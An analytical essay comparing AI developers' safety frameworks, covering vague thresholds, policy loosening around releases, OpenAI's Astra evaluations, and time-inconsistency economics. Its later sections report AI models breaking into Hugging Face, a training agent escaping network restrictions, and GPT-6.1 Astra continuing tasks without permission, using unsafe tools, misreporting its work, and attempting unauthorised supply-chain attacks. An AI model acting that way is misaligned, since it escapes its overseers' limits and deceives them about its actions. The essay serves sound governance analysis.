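### Current wording from three developers

A threshold's wording can be loose in the capability it describes, the indicator that stands in for that capability, or the safeguard it requires. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. The latest published version of OpenAI's framework appears to be the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), although The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from the version that Stelling and colleagues scored.

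| Part | Developer and wording | What assessors could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Anthropic: "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |
| Capability | OpenAI: exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and how well defended |
| Capability | Google DeepMind: "heightened risk of severe harm" | How much risk, and how much harm |
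| Indicator | Anthropic: "double the rate of progress" | What the ordinary rate would have been |
| Safeguard | OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize" risk | How much risk may remain |
| Safeguard | Google DeepMind: measures that a response "may include" | Whether any measure is compulsory |

Suppose a model, working alone, breaks into 5 of 30 well-protected systems. Some assessors would call that "many" and others would not. OpenAI still judged that Astra had crossed this threshold, so a developer that is willing to act can do so despite loose wording. But outsiders could not have worked out beforehand what Astra had to do to cross it, and they would have had little basis for objecting if OpenAI had decided that Astra had not.

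Anthropic has made one capability threshold more definite without using a test score. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a model that could replace scarce world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that there might be hundreds of such specialists, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and that the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. With these details, two assessors would picture roughly the same danger, though they could still disagree about which test results would show that a model poses it.

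Anthropic deliberately leaves open which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It says AI is developing too quickly for it to give "highly specific advance detail", and concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. OpenAI is more exact about AI that improves AI. One of its thresholds is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Assessors could check the dates, but they might disagree about which models are a generation apart. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), as "CCL not reached". Readers can't tell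 from that verdict alone how close the model came.

Safeguards are often the vaguest part of a framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Nineteen months later, it said the question at each stage of development was whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for describing what its protections against misuse should achieve, but 10% on security against theft, because OpenAI did not state what level of security would be enough.

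Comparing a safeguard with something that already exists can make it easier to check. Anthropic plans to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. An assessor could give both groups the same model and count what they find. However, Anthropic presents this as a goal for itself, not as a condition for releasing a model.

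### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic and METR have both applied the "double the rate of progress" threshold to Anthropic's data. Under the policy, the rate has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years would. Because improvements compound, a model line that normally improves 9-fold a year would have to improve about 81-fold (9²), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares the pace with both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without that help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

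In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speedup. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report.

On Anthropic's illustrative 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold progress (9^1.97). An assessor who put the baseline at 8-fold would read the same progress as a factor of 2.08 and conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Nobody can observe the baseline, because it is the progress that would have happened without AI. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, though they weren't confident.

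On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a filing to US regulators that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

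Anthropic used the looser word "expect" so that it could act earlier, since benchmark trends show a speedup only after the research behind it is finished. But Zinner points out that readers cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing.

### What the scores for twelve frameworks measure

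Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria in their December 2025 assessment, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 meant no mention and 100% meant an exemplary commitment. Companies scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores.

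| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

The risk-analysis column reflects precision better because it includes the criteria on thresholds and indicators. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their risk indicators. None scored above 10% for quantifying safeguards against misuse, such as by requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.

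The overall score is a poor measure of how precise a company's thresholds are. A company could raise it by appointing a risk officer or involving its internal auditors, without making any threshold more precise. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high.

The scoring method doesn't show how closely independent assessors would agree, because the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. The team also acknowledges that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. Its organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for an earlier version of its policy, version 2.2.

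Companies may have a legal reason to keep their thresholds vague. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can create liability, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

### Precursor capabilities

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing broad capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. In the cyberattack example, these might include mapping a network, stealing a password and using it on a second machine. A developer would test for each skill and add protections when the model acquired it, well before the model could carry out a whole attack.

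As with METR's indicator tasks, failing a precursor test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than passing is evidence that it has one, since many harmless programs can map a network. A pass is therefore more useful as an early warning than as evidence that a model is dangerous. A model that fails may still be dangerous if an attacker can supply the missing skill with another program or a human helper.

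Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on the list so that every company tests for the same things. He acknowledges that experts may not agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, that new abilities may appear too fast for any list to keep up, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He also notes that companies might more easily agree on a fuller definition of a phrase they already use. He proposes starting with the skills that experts do agree on, first through the Frontier Model Forum and later through the slower standards bodies.

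This seems a workable way to tighten the capability and the indicator, but it does less for the safeguard. Under Pistillo's proposal, a developer that finds certain precursors would have to pause unless it could show, in a safety case, that the model was safe. Someone would still have to judge whether the safety case was convincing, and Pistillo says today's safety cases are best guesses compared with those in nuclear power or aviation.

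### The case for broad thresholds

Broad wording has serious defenders, because the danger of a given score depends on who can use the model, what protections surround it and what attackers can already do. A model that takes control of 40% of the simulated networks may be tolerable behind strict access controls but not as a free download. The same score can also become more dangerous as attackers acquire better tools. A developer that set its threshold at 50% two years ago might have to treat a model scoring below that as safe even though its staff could see that it was not.

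Anthropic's earlier policy also relied on ongoing assessment for some abilities where the right threshold was unclear, which is more honest than inventing a number. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly concedes that interpreting shared safety standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

A precise number also gives developers something to train towards. A company that knows its model must stay below 50% on a particular set of networks can weaken the model on those networks and leave it just as dangerous elsewhere. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers who see the score after each change will tend to keep the changes that lower it.

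An exact threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, used with other evaluations, as the basis for thresholds that all developers would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has about 5.3 (8^0.8). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*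 (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

### Exact indicators under a broad threshold

These arguments count against using a number alone, but a developer can keep the broad threshold and attach exact indicators to it, with a rule for when the two conflict. In the novice study, the threshold would still be "significantly help", and the indicator would be the strict rule that the whole confidence interval must lie below 10 percentage points. If the model fails the indicator, the developer treats it as over the threshold. If it passes, a panel that includes outsiders can still find that the threshold has been crossed, and it publishes its reasons. Only an outside assessor can approve treating a model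 that fails the indicator as under the threshold.

This rule deals fairly well with training to the test, since a good score no longer guarantees clearance. It adapts more easily to context that raises the risk than to context that lowers it. The panel can respond to a new kind of attacker straight away, while a developer that thinks a high score is harmless has to persuade someone else. The rule misses fewer dangerous models but causes more false alarms. Suppose the indicator misses 10% of dangerous models, the panel misses 30%, and their errors are independent. Together they will miss 3%. But if the indicator wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the panel 20%, the developer will restrict 24% of its safe models.

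When nobody knows what to measure, the developer can't tie a threshold to an exact indicator, but it can set a date for choosing one and state which safeguards will apply until then. Without these commitments, "ongoing assessment" can continue indefinitely.

A developer could treat "sufficiently minimize" in the same way. It might require that 299 independent jailbreak attempts by testers all fail, which would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. This result would apply only to attempts like the testers' own. A real attacker who finds a working method could reuse it every time, so the panel would still need the power to reject safeguards that had passed the test.

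## Releases where thresholds or readings changed after testing

A developer with a loosely worded threshold can reach either verdict without changing a word. If the wording is tighter, a developer that wants a different verdict has to change something. Suppose the imaginary developer's model takes over 96 of the 200 simulated networks, eight too many to pass. The developer could:

- raise the threshold, so that only help to professional criminals counts as dangerous;
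- replace the indicator, for example with a new set of networks;
- weaken the required safeguard, so that failing the test costs less;
- change the reading of the result, for example by dropping some of the networks as faulty.

Each of these can also become more cautious. Outsiders can usually spot a changed threshold or required safeguard by comparing two editions of a policy, but they will seldom notice a changed indicator or reading unless the developer published its evaluation plan.

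### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Under its policy, the company had to apply level 3 as soon as it could not rule out that a model needed it. Level 3 included security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Until May 2025, this 
included theft by the company's own employees.

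On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made its level 3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring its security to stop employees who had any access to "systems that process model weights", a group the company calls "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that level 3 was in place. Anthropic disclosed the change on a web page that lists each edition of the policy and shows what changed.

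Critics said that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access. They added that criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a standard that leaves out these employees may not stop outsiders either. Their most serious worry was that Anthropic's security had never met the old standard, only the new one. In that case, if the company knew before 14 May that Opus 4 needed level 3, it might have been breaking its own policy.

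Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the danger from AI that automates research does not depend on theft. The critics disagreed on both points, because thieves might want the model for other reasons and a stolen model could then spread widely.

The timing is weak evidence of a motive, even though it looks suspicious. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, about 140 days apart on average. If it had revised the policy at random times, a revision would have fallen in the eight days before a given release about 6% of the time, so coincidence is not the most likely explanation. But the staff finishing a set of safeguards are the people most likely to discover that a requirement is impractical or badly drafted. They would ask for a change just before the release whether they wanted to fix a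 mistake or avoid missing a deadline.

Outsiders could judge the case better if they knew when Anthropic first concluded that it could not rule out level 3 for Opus 4. If it did so before 14 May, it needed either security that met the old standard or temporary restrictions on the model. If it did so later, it did not necessarily break any rule, but it left the decision until the last eight days before release.

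Some observers defended late changes in principle, arguing that a developer understands a risk better as it gets closer, so an unbiased company would sometimes lower a requirement at the last minute. That is true, but one reason to publish a policy is to let outsiders criticise it before the company applies it, and eight days gave them little time.

### An unclear result treated as a bad one

Anthropic applied level 3 to Opus 4 without having established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company as calling this a "precautionary and provisional action" that it took because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models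 had.

Anthropic's policy already stated what to do if a result was unclear, so the company did not have to decide this just before the release. It applied the level 3 safeguards but kept the option of returning the model to level 2 if later tests showed that level 3 was unnecessary.

A developer can more easily treat an unclear result as a bad one if the safeguards that follow are less demanding. An assessment of how careful Anthropic was with Opus 4 should therefore consider both its cautious reading and its narrower security standard.

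### The warning-sign evaluations that Anthropic promised

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level. According to Obsolete, Anthropic promised to have both the capability thresholds for level 4 and "warning sign evaluations" ready before it trained a level 3 model. These evaluations would have indicated that a model was getting close to the next level.

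Anthropic dropped the promise when it reorganised its levels in October 2024, about seven months before it released Opus 4. The change loosened the policy, but it is very unlikely to have been a response to Opus 4's final test results. Anthropic recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not explicitly mention it in the main version history. According to a comment under the Obsolete article, the company replaced the promise with a commitment to redefine its thresholds whenever it reached a new level.

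Obsolete reported the missing evaluations on the day Opus 4 was released. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later pointed out that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

Obsolete has the stronger argument. When Anthropic announced that it had ruled out a need for level 4 safeguards, readers could compare that verdict with a described threshold, but not with the published indicators that the company had once promised. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change and the board must approve it after consulting the company's trust. As the spokesperson described it, that procedure still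 sets no limit on when they can change the policy.

### The AI research threshold in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to have two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to produce what it called an affirmative case, which identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of developers' policies, quotes this requirement.

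On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the two thresholds with one, a doubling of the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that the company had already used this definition to make the higher threshold measurable. In effect, Anthropic kept the higher threshold and removed the lower one. It also stopped promising an affirmative case and instead recommended that all developers produce a "strong argument" at the new threshold.

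How much this loosened the policy depends on how much a model that could do a junior researcher's job would speed up research. In 2025, rough outside estimates of the speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 2 times. At 1.5 times, a model could pass the old lower threshold and still be well short of the new one, while at 2 times the thresholds nearly coincide. A model might also double the pace of research by helping senior researchers without being able to replace a junior one, in which case it would reach the new threshold before the old lower one.

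Anthropic announced the change publicly, and Williams and Freund do not link it to any test result. The company defended the new policy as a whole by arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It dropped its promise to pause in the same revision. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but came to prefer that the company say honestly what it would do rather than make promises it would not keep. They think Anthropic's new Risk Reports may supply some of the analysis that the affirmative case would have contained. They warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

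Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the new threshold. If one of its models could do a junior researcher's whole job at some point in the previous nine months, the company had no commitment to write an affirmative case about it.

In the February revision, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, and gave no explanation. Cyber operations had only been an ability under assessment, not a formal category. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop theft by states, but it made this a recommendation for the industry instead. But it kept its existing safeguards, and it added a category for sabotage by models with wide access to sensitive systems.

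### The categories OpenAI dropped in April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous abilities to track. The company removed persuasion on 15 April 2025 and now tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A second list covers possible dangers that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves, and models that deliberately underperform in tests.

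Since OpenAI changed its framework, no test score for persuasion can trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the change in a public post and did not connect it with any model's results. Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk".

That goes a little too far. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. For the framework to track an ability, the risk must meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these persuasion fails. The last criterion is a reasonable guess, since a manipulation campaign usually takes time and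 someone may be able to stop it partway.

The criteria would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published them before it decided which categories to drop. It announced both at the same time, so readers cannot tell whether it wrote the criteria to fit decisions it had already made.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI set the wording of its Critical threshold for cybersecurity more than a year before it tested Astra. The threshold does not include a test score. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the level below, High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

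OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this reading on a few days of results and some expert assessments, and announced it the next day, 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had told a reporter first. By 1 September, the reading had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Both announcements describe the threshold in the same words, so it had not changed.

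OpenAI also changed an indicator after seeing a result. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. A perfect score can mean that the model is very capable or that the answers were in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Replacing the test after a suspiciously high score was sensible, and the change was unlikely to favor Astra because leaked answers could no longer raise its score.

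Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI based its verdict on all this evidence. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted the vague wording to its own product's disadvantage.

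OpenAI's judgement about the safeguards is harder to check. In the post that announced the Critical rating, OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The overview reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The post gives no pass mark for this test. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI relies on classifiers, monitoring and access limits to stop such an attacker. It may be right, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare with the result.

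Because OpenAI announced the rating and the safeguards together, it is also unclear which came first. If a developer declares a threshold crossed only when the safeguards are ready, the threshold will never stop anything. The order mattered less in this case because OpenAI had already paused, on 7 August, the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules.

### A framework under revision

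OpenAI announced that it would change its framework while it was still using it to decide about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

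OpenAI applied the existing text of its framework on 1 September, which avoided the risk that a rewrite at that moment could change the threshold so that Astra no longer met it. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a new framework. In November, it described new practices, including a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

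OpenAI made its required safeguards stricter in August. It had previously monitored the kinds of work it considered riskiest. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

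The Next Web noted that one reason for the change was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Who was applying the framework is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

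Under one of the new rules, if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Later, on 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff seem to have departed from the rule, unless the alert was not of the most urgent kind. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

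OpenAI also updated some of its alignment evaluations after the release. It noted the change on 22 September in the change log of Astra's system card and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). A dated note like this takes very little effort and lets readers see that the test has changed.

OpenAI has since given a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. For both Critical models, the rating led to restrictions on who could use the most dangerous abilities rather than a permanent halt.

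### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed it in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

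In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on persistence, but OpenAI treated the failures as decisive instead of releasing the model on the strength of that improvement.

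This is good evidence that a bad result can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company follows criteria fixed in advance, because OpenAI had not published the standard that the model failed to meet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it was the same standard that GPT-6 Astra had met a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope in the company's tests. According to Mint, AISI found that in simulations the same model was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The two sets of tests may measure different situations. But if OpenAI had chosen AISI's test as its measure of staying in scope, GPT-6 Astra would have looked like a step backwards.

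The announcement came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while OpenAI was under heavy criticism for earlier incidents. This timing is no better evidence that OpenAI wanted to appear careful than the eight days before Opus 4 are of Anthropic's motive.

### What outsiders can see

Google DeepMind has no similarly documented case, but this is only weak evidence that its criteria haven't changed. Under its 2025 policy, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Obsolete reports that in spring 2025 the company published no safety report on its flagship model until weeks after the release, and that the first version had few details. With so little information, outsiders could easily miss a changed indicator or a lenient reading.

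A similar problem affects the cases from Anthropic and OpenAI. All the clear loosening was in written policies, where anyone could compare the old text with the new, while the readings that became public were cautious. Lenient readings are probably more common than the table suggests, because a company has good reason to announce a cautious reading and seldom has to explain a lenient one. Developers may also be stricter when interpreting results than when writing policies.

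| Case | Kind of change | Direction | Timing | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops promised warning-sign evaluations | Indicator | Looser | October 2024, seven months before the Opus 4 release | Anthropic, in a marked-up policy; Obsolete publicised it |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Threshold | Looser | April 2025, not tied to a result | OpenAI |
| Anthropic exempts some insiders from its security standard | Required safeguard | Looser | Eight days before the Opus 4 release; date of the decisive results unknown | Anthropic, in its version history |
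| Anthropic applies level 3 to Opus 4 | Reading | Cautious | After unclear results, before release | Anthropic |
| Anthropic removes the lower AI research threshold | Threshold | Looser | February 2026, not tied to a result | Anthropic |
| OpenAI replaces a saturated cyber test | Indicator | Stricter | After Astra scored 100% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI extends monitoring | Required safeguard | Stricter | After the Hugging Face breach; extended further for Astra on 7 August | OpenAI |
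| OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Reading | Cautious | 25 days after it first could not rule this out | OpenAI |
| OpenAI updates Astra's alignment evaluations | Indicator | Unclear | After release | OpenAI, in a change log |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Reading, against an unpublished bar | Cautious | After internal tests, before the planned release | *The Wall Street Journal*, then OpenAI |

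## Why promises made in advance are hard to keep

The policies that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened were promises about what they would do later. A developer can make such a promise sincerely and still prefer to break it when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when made is no longer best for its maker when it has to be carried out.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this problem with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. They build, and the army's engineers follow with dams and levees. This can happen even to a sensible and honest government if it does what seems best at each moment. The idea helped to earn Kydland and Prescott the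 2004 Nobel Prize in economics (Money and Banking, *Time Consistency*).

### Inflation and the temptation to surprise

Their main example is inflation. Firms and workers often agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. A central bank can therefore reduce unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected.

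Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, express the bank's problem as a loss, z, that it wants to keep as low as possible:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the damage from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. Suppose a is 1 and b is 4. If the bank promises zero inflation, and people believe the promise and the bank keeps it, the loss is 0. If people believe the promise and the bank breaks it, the bank's best choice is 4% inflation (b/a), which gives a loss of −8, meaning a gain.

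People who understand this will expect 4% inflation from the start. The bank's best choice is still 4%, but because everyone expects it, it creates no extra jobs, and the loss is 8.

### The same problem for a developer

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that crosses a threshold, and tests find that its new model has crossed it. To use illustrative numbers, the trust that a believed promise earns from customers, regulators and recruits is worth 40 to the developer. Releasing the model is worth 50, but the developer would lose 20 from the harm it would itself bear, such as lawsuits.

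| What happens | Trust | Release, less harm | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe the promise and the developer breaks it | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Outsiders believe the promise and the developer keeps it | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The developer never promises, or outsiders foresee a breach | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Before the tests, the developer would willingly bind itself to its promise, because its payoff is 40 if outsiders trust it and it keeps its word, but only 30 if they don't trust it. Once it has their trust, breaking the promise would gain it another 30, so it will keep the promise only if it would lose more than 30 by breaking it. Outsiders who foresee a breach withhold their trust, which leaves the developer with 30.

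The table does not include harm to everyone else. Even if the release caused the public 500 in harm, the developer would gain 30 by breaking its promise.

Some promises are not worth making even if the developer could keep them. If release were worth 80, the developer would get 60 by never promising and only 40 by making the promise and keeping it. The dispute about Anthropic's pause commitment is partly about whether the commitment was hard to keep or a mistake from the start.

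### Remedies that economists have studied

Reputation is the easiest remedy. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who catch the bank breaking its rule expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. This can enforce a rule that allows some inflation, but not a rule of zero inflation, because the bank would gain 8 now and lose 8 only later by breaking it, and the later loss counts for less. If the bank values a loss next year at 90% of a loss today, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2%. At 50%, the lowest is about 1.3%.

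The developer in the example would lose 10 on each later model that crossed a threshold, because it would get 30 instead of 40. These losses would outweigh the gain of 30 only if outsiders withheld their trust for at least four such models. If the developer values each later release at most three quarters as much as the one before it, even permanent distrust will not deter it. Barro and Gordon note that their mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the game will end, since nobody protects a reputation they will never use again. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race may think it is in that position.

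Outsiders also have to notice the breach. If a test result is ambiguous, the developer can read it as below the threshold, release the model and keep their trust. It then gets the full 70 while appearing to have kept its promise.

Another remedy is to give the decision to someone stricter. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker who acts as if a were 4 would choose 1% inflation instead of 4%. A developer could similarly let an independent board decide on releases. If the board counts the harm at 60 instead of 20, it will see release as a loss of 10 and refuse.

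This works only if the developer cannot replace the board or rewrite the rules it applies. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic leaves the final decision on a risk assessment to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the company's trust need to explicitly approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

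Economists have also studied contracts that penalise a central banker for high inflation. A developer could similarly sign a contract to pay more than 30 if it released a model over the threshold. This would work only if the other party wanted the money more than the release. An investor who stood to profit from the model would probably waive the penalty.

A law can impose a penalty that no investor can waive, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter violations. California's maximum fine for a developer that violates its own framework is $1 million, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model. The developer may also be able to avoid the fine by changing the framework first.

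Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple, so that anyone could see a deviation, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested a two-year delay before new rules took effect. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect. In May 2025, it relaxed a security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4. Two years would be a very long delay in AI, but even one month would have kept the earlier standard in force for that release.

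### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Unlike a central bank, a developer has rivals. If one of them releases an equally dangerous model, the developer will bear some of the harm even if it holds its own model back. Suppose it would bear 15 of the 20 in harm anyway, and that its own release is still worth 50. Keeping the promise now yields 25 (40 − 15), less than the 30 (50 − 20) it would get by never promising. The developer would then choose not to bind itself, even if it had a perfect way to do so.

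A central bank also makes the same kind of decision many times, and official statistics show everyone the inflation that follows. An AI developer makes far fewer release decisions, usually tests its own models, and may do irreversible harm the first time it breaks a promise.

Binding a developer is more important than binding the central bank in Barro and Gordon's model, because a developer that breaks its promise may profit while others suffer the harm. The bank wants what the public wants, so if it succeeded in creating surprise inflation, the public would be better off.

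### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it removed this language, along with the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company now lists its stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

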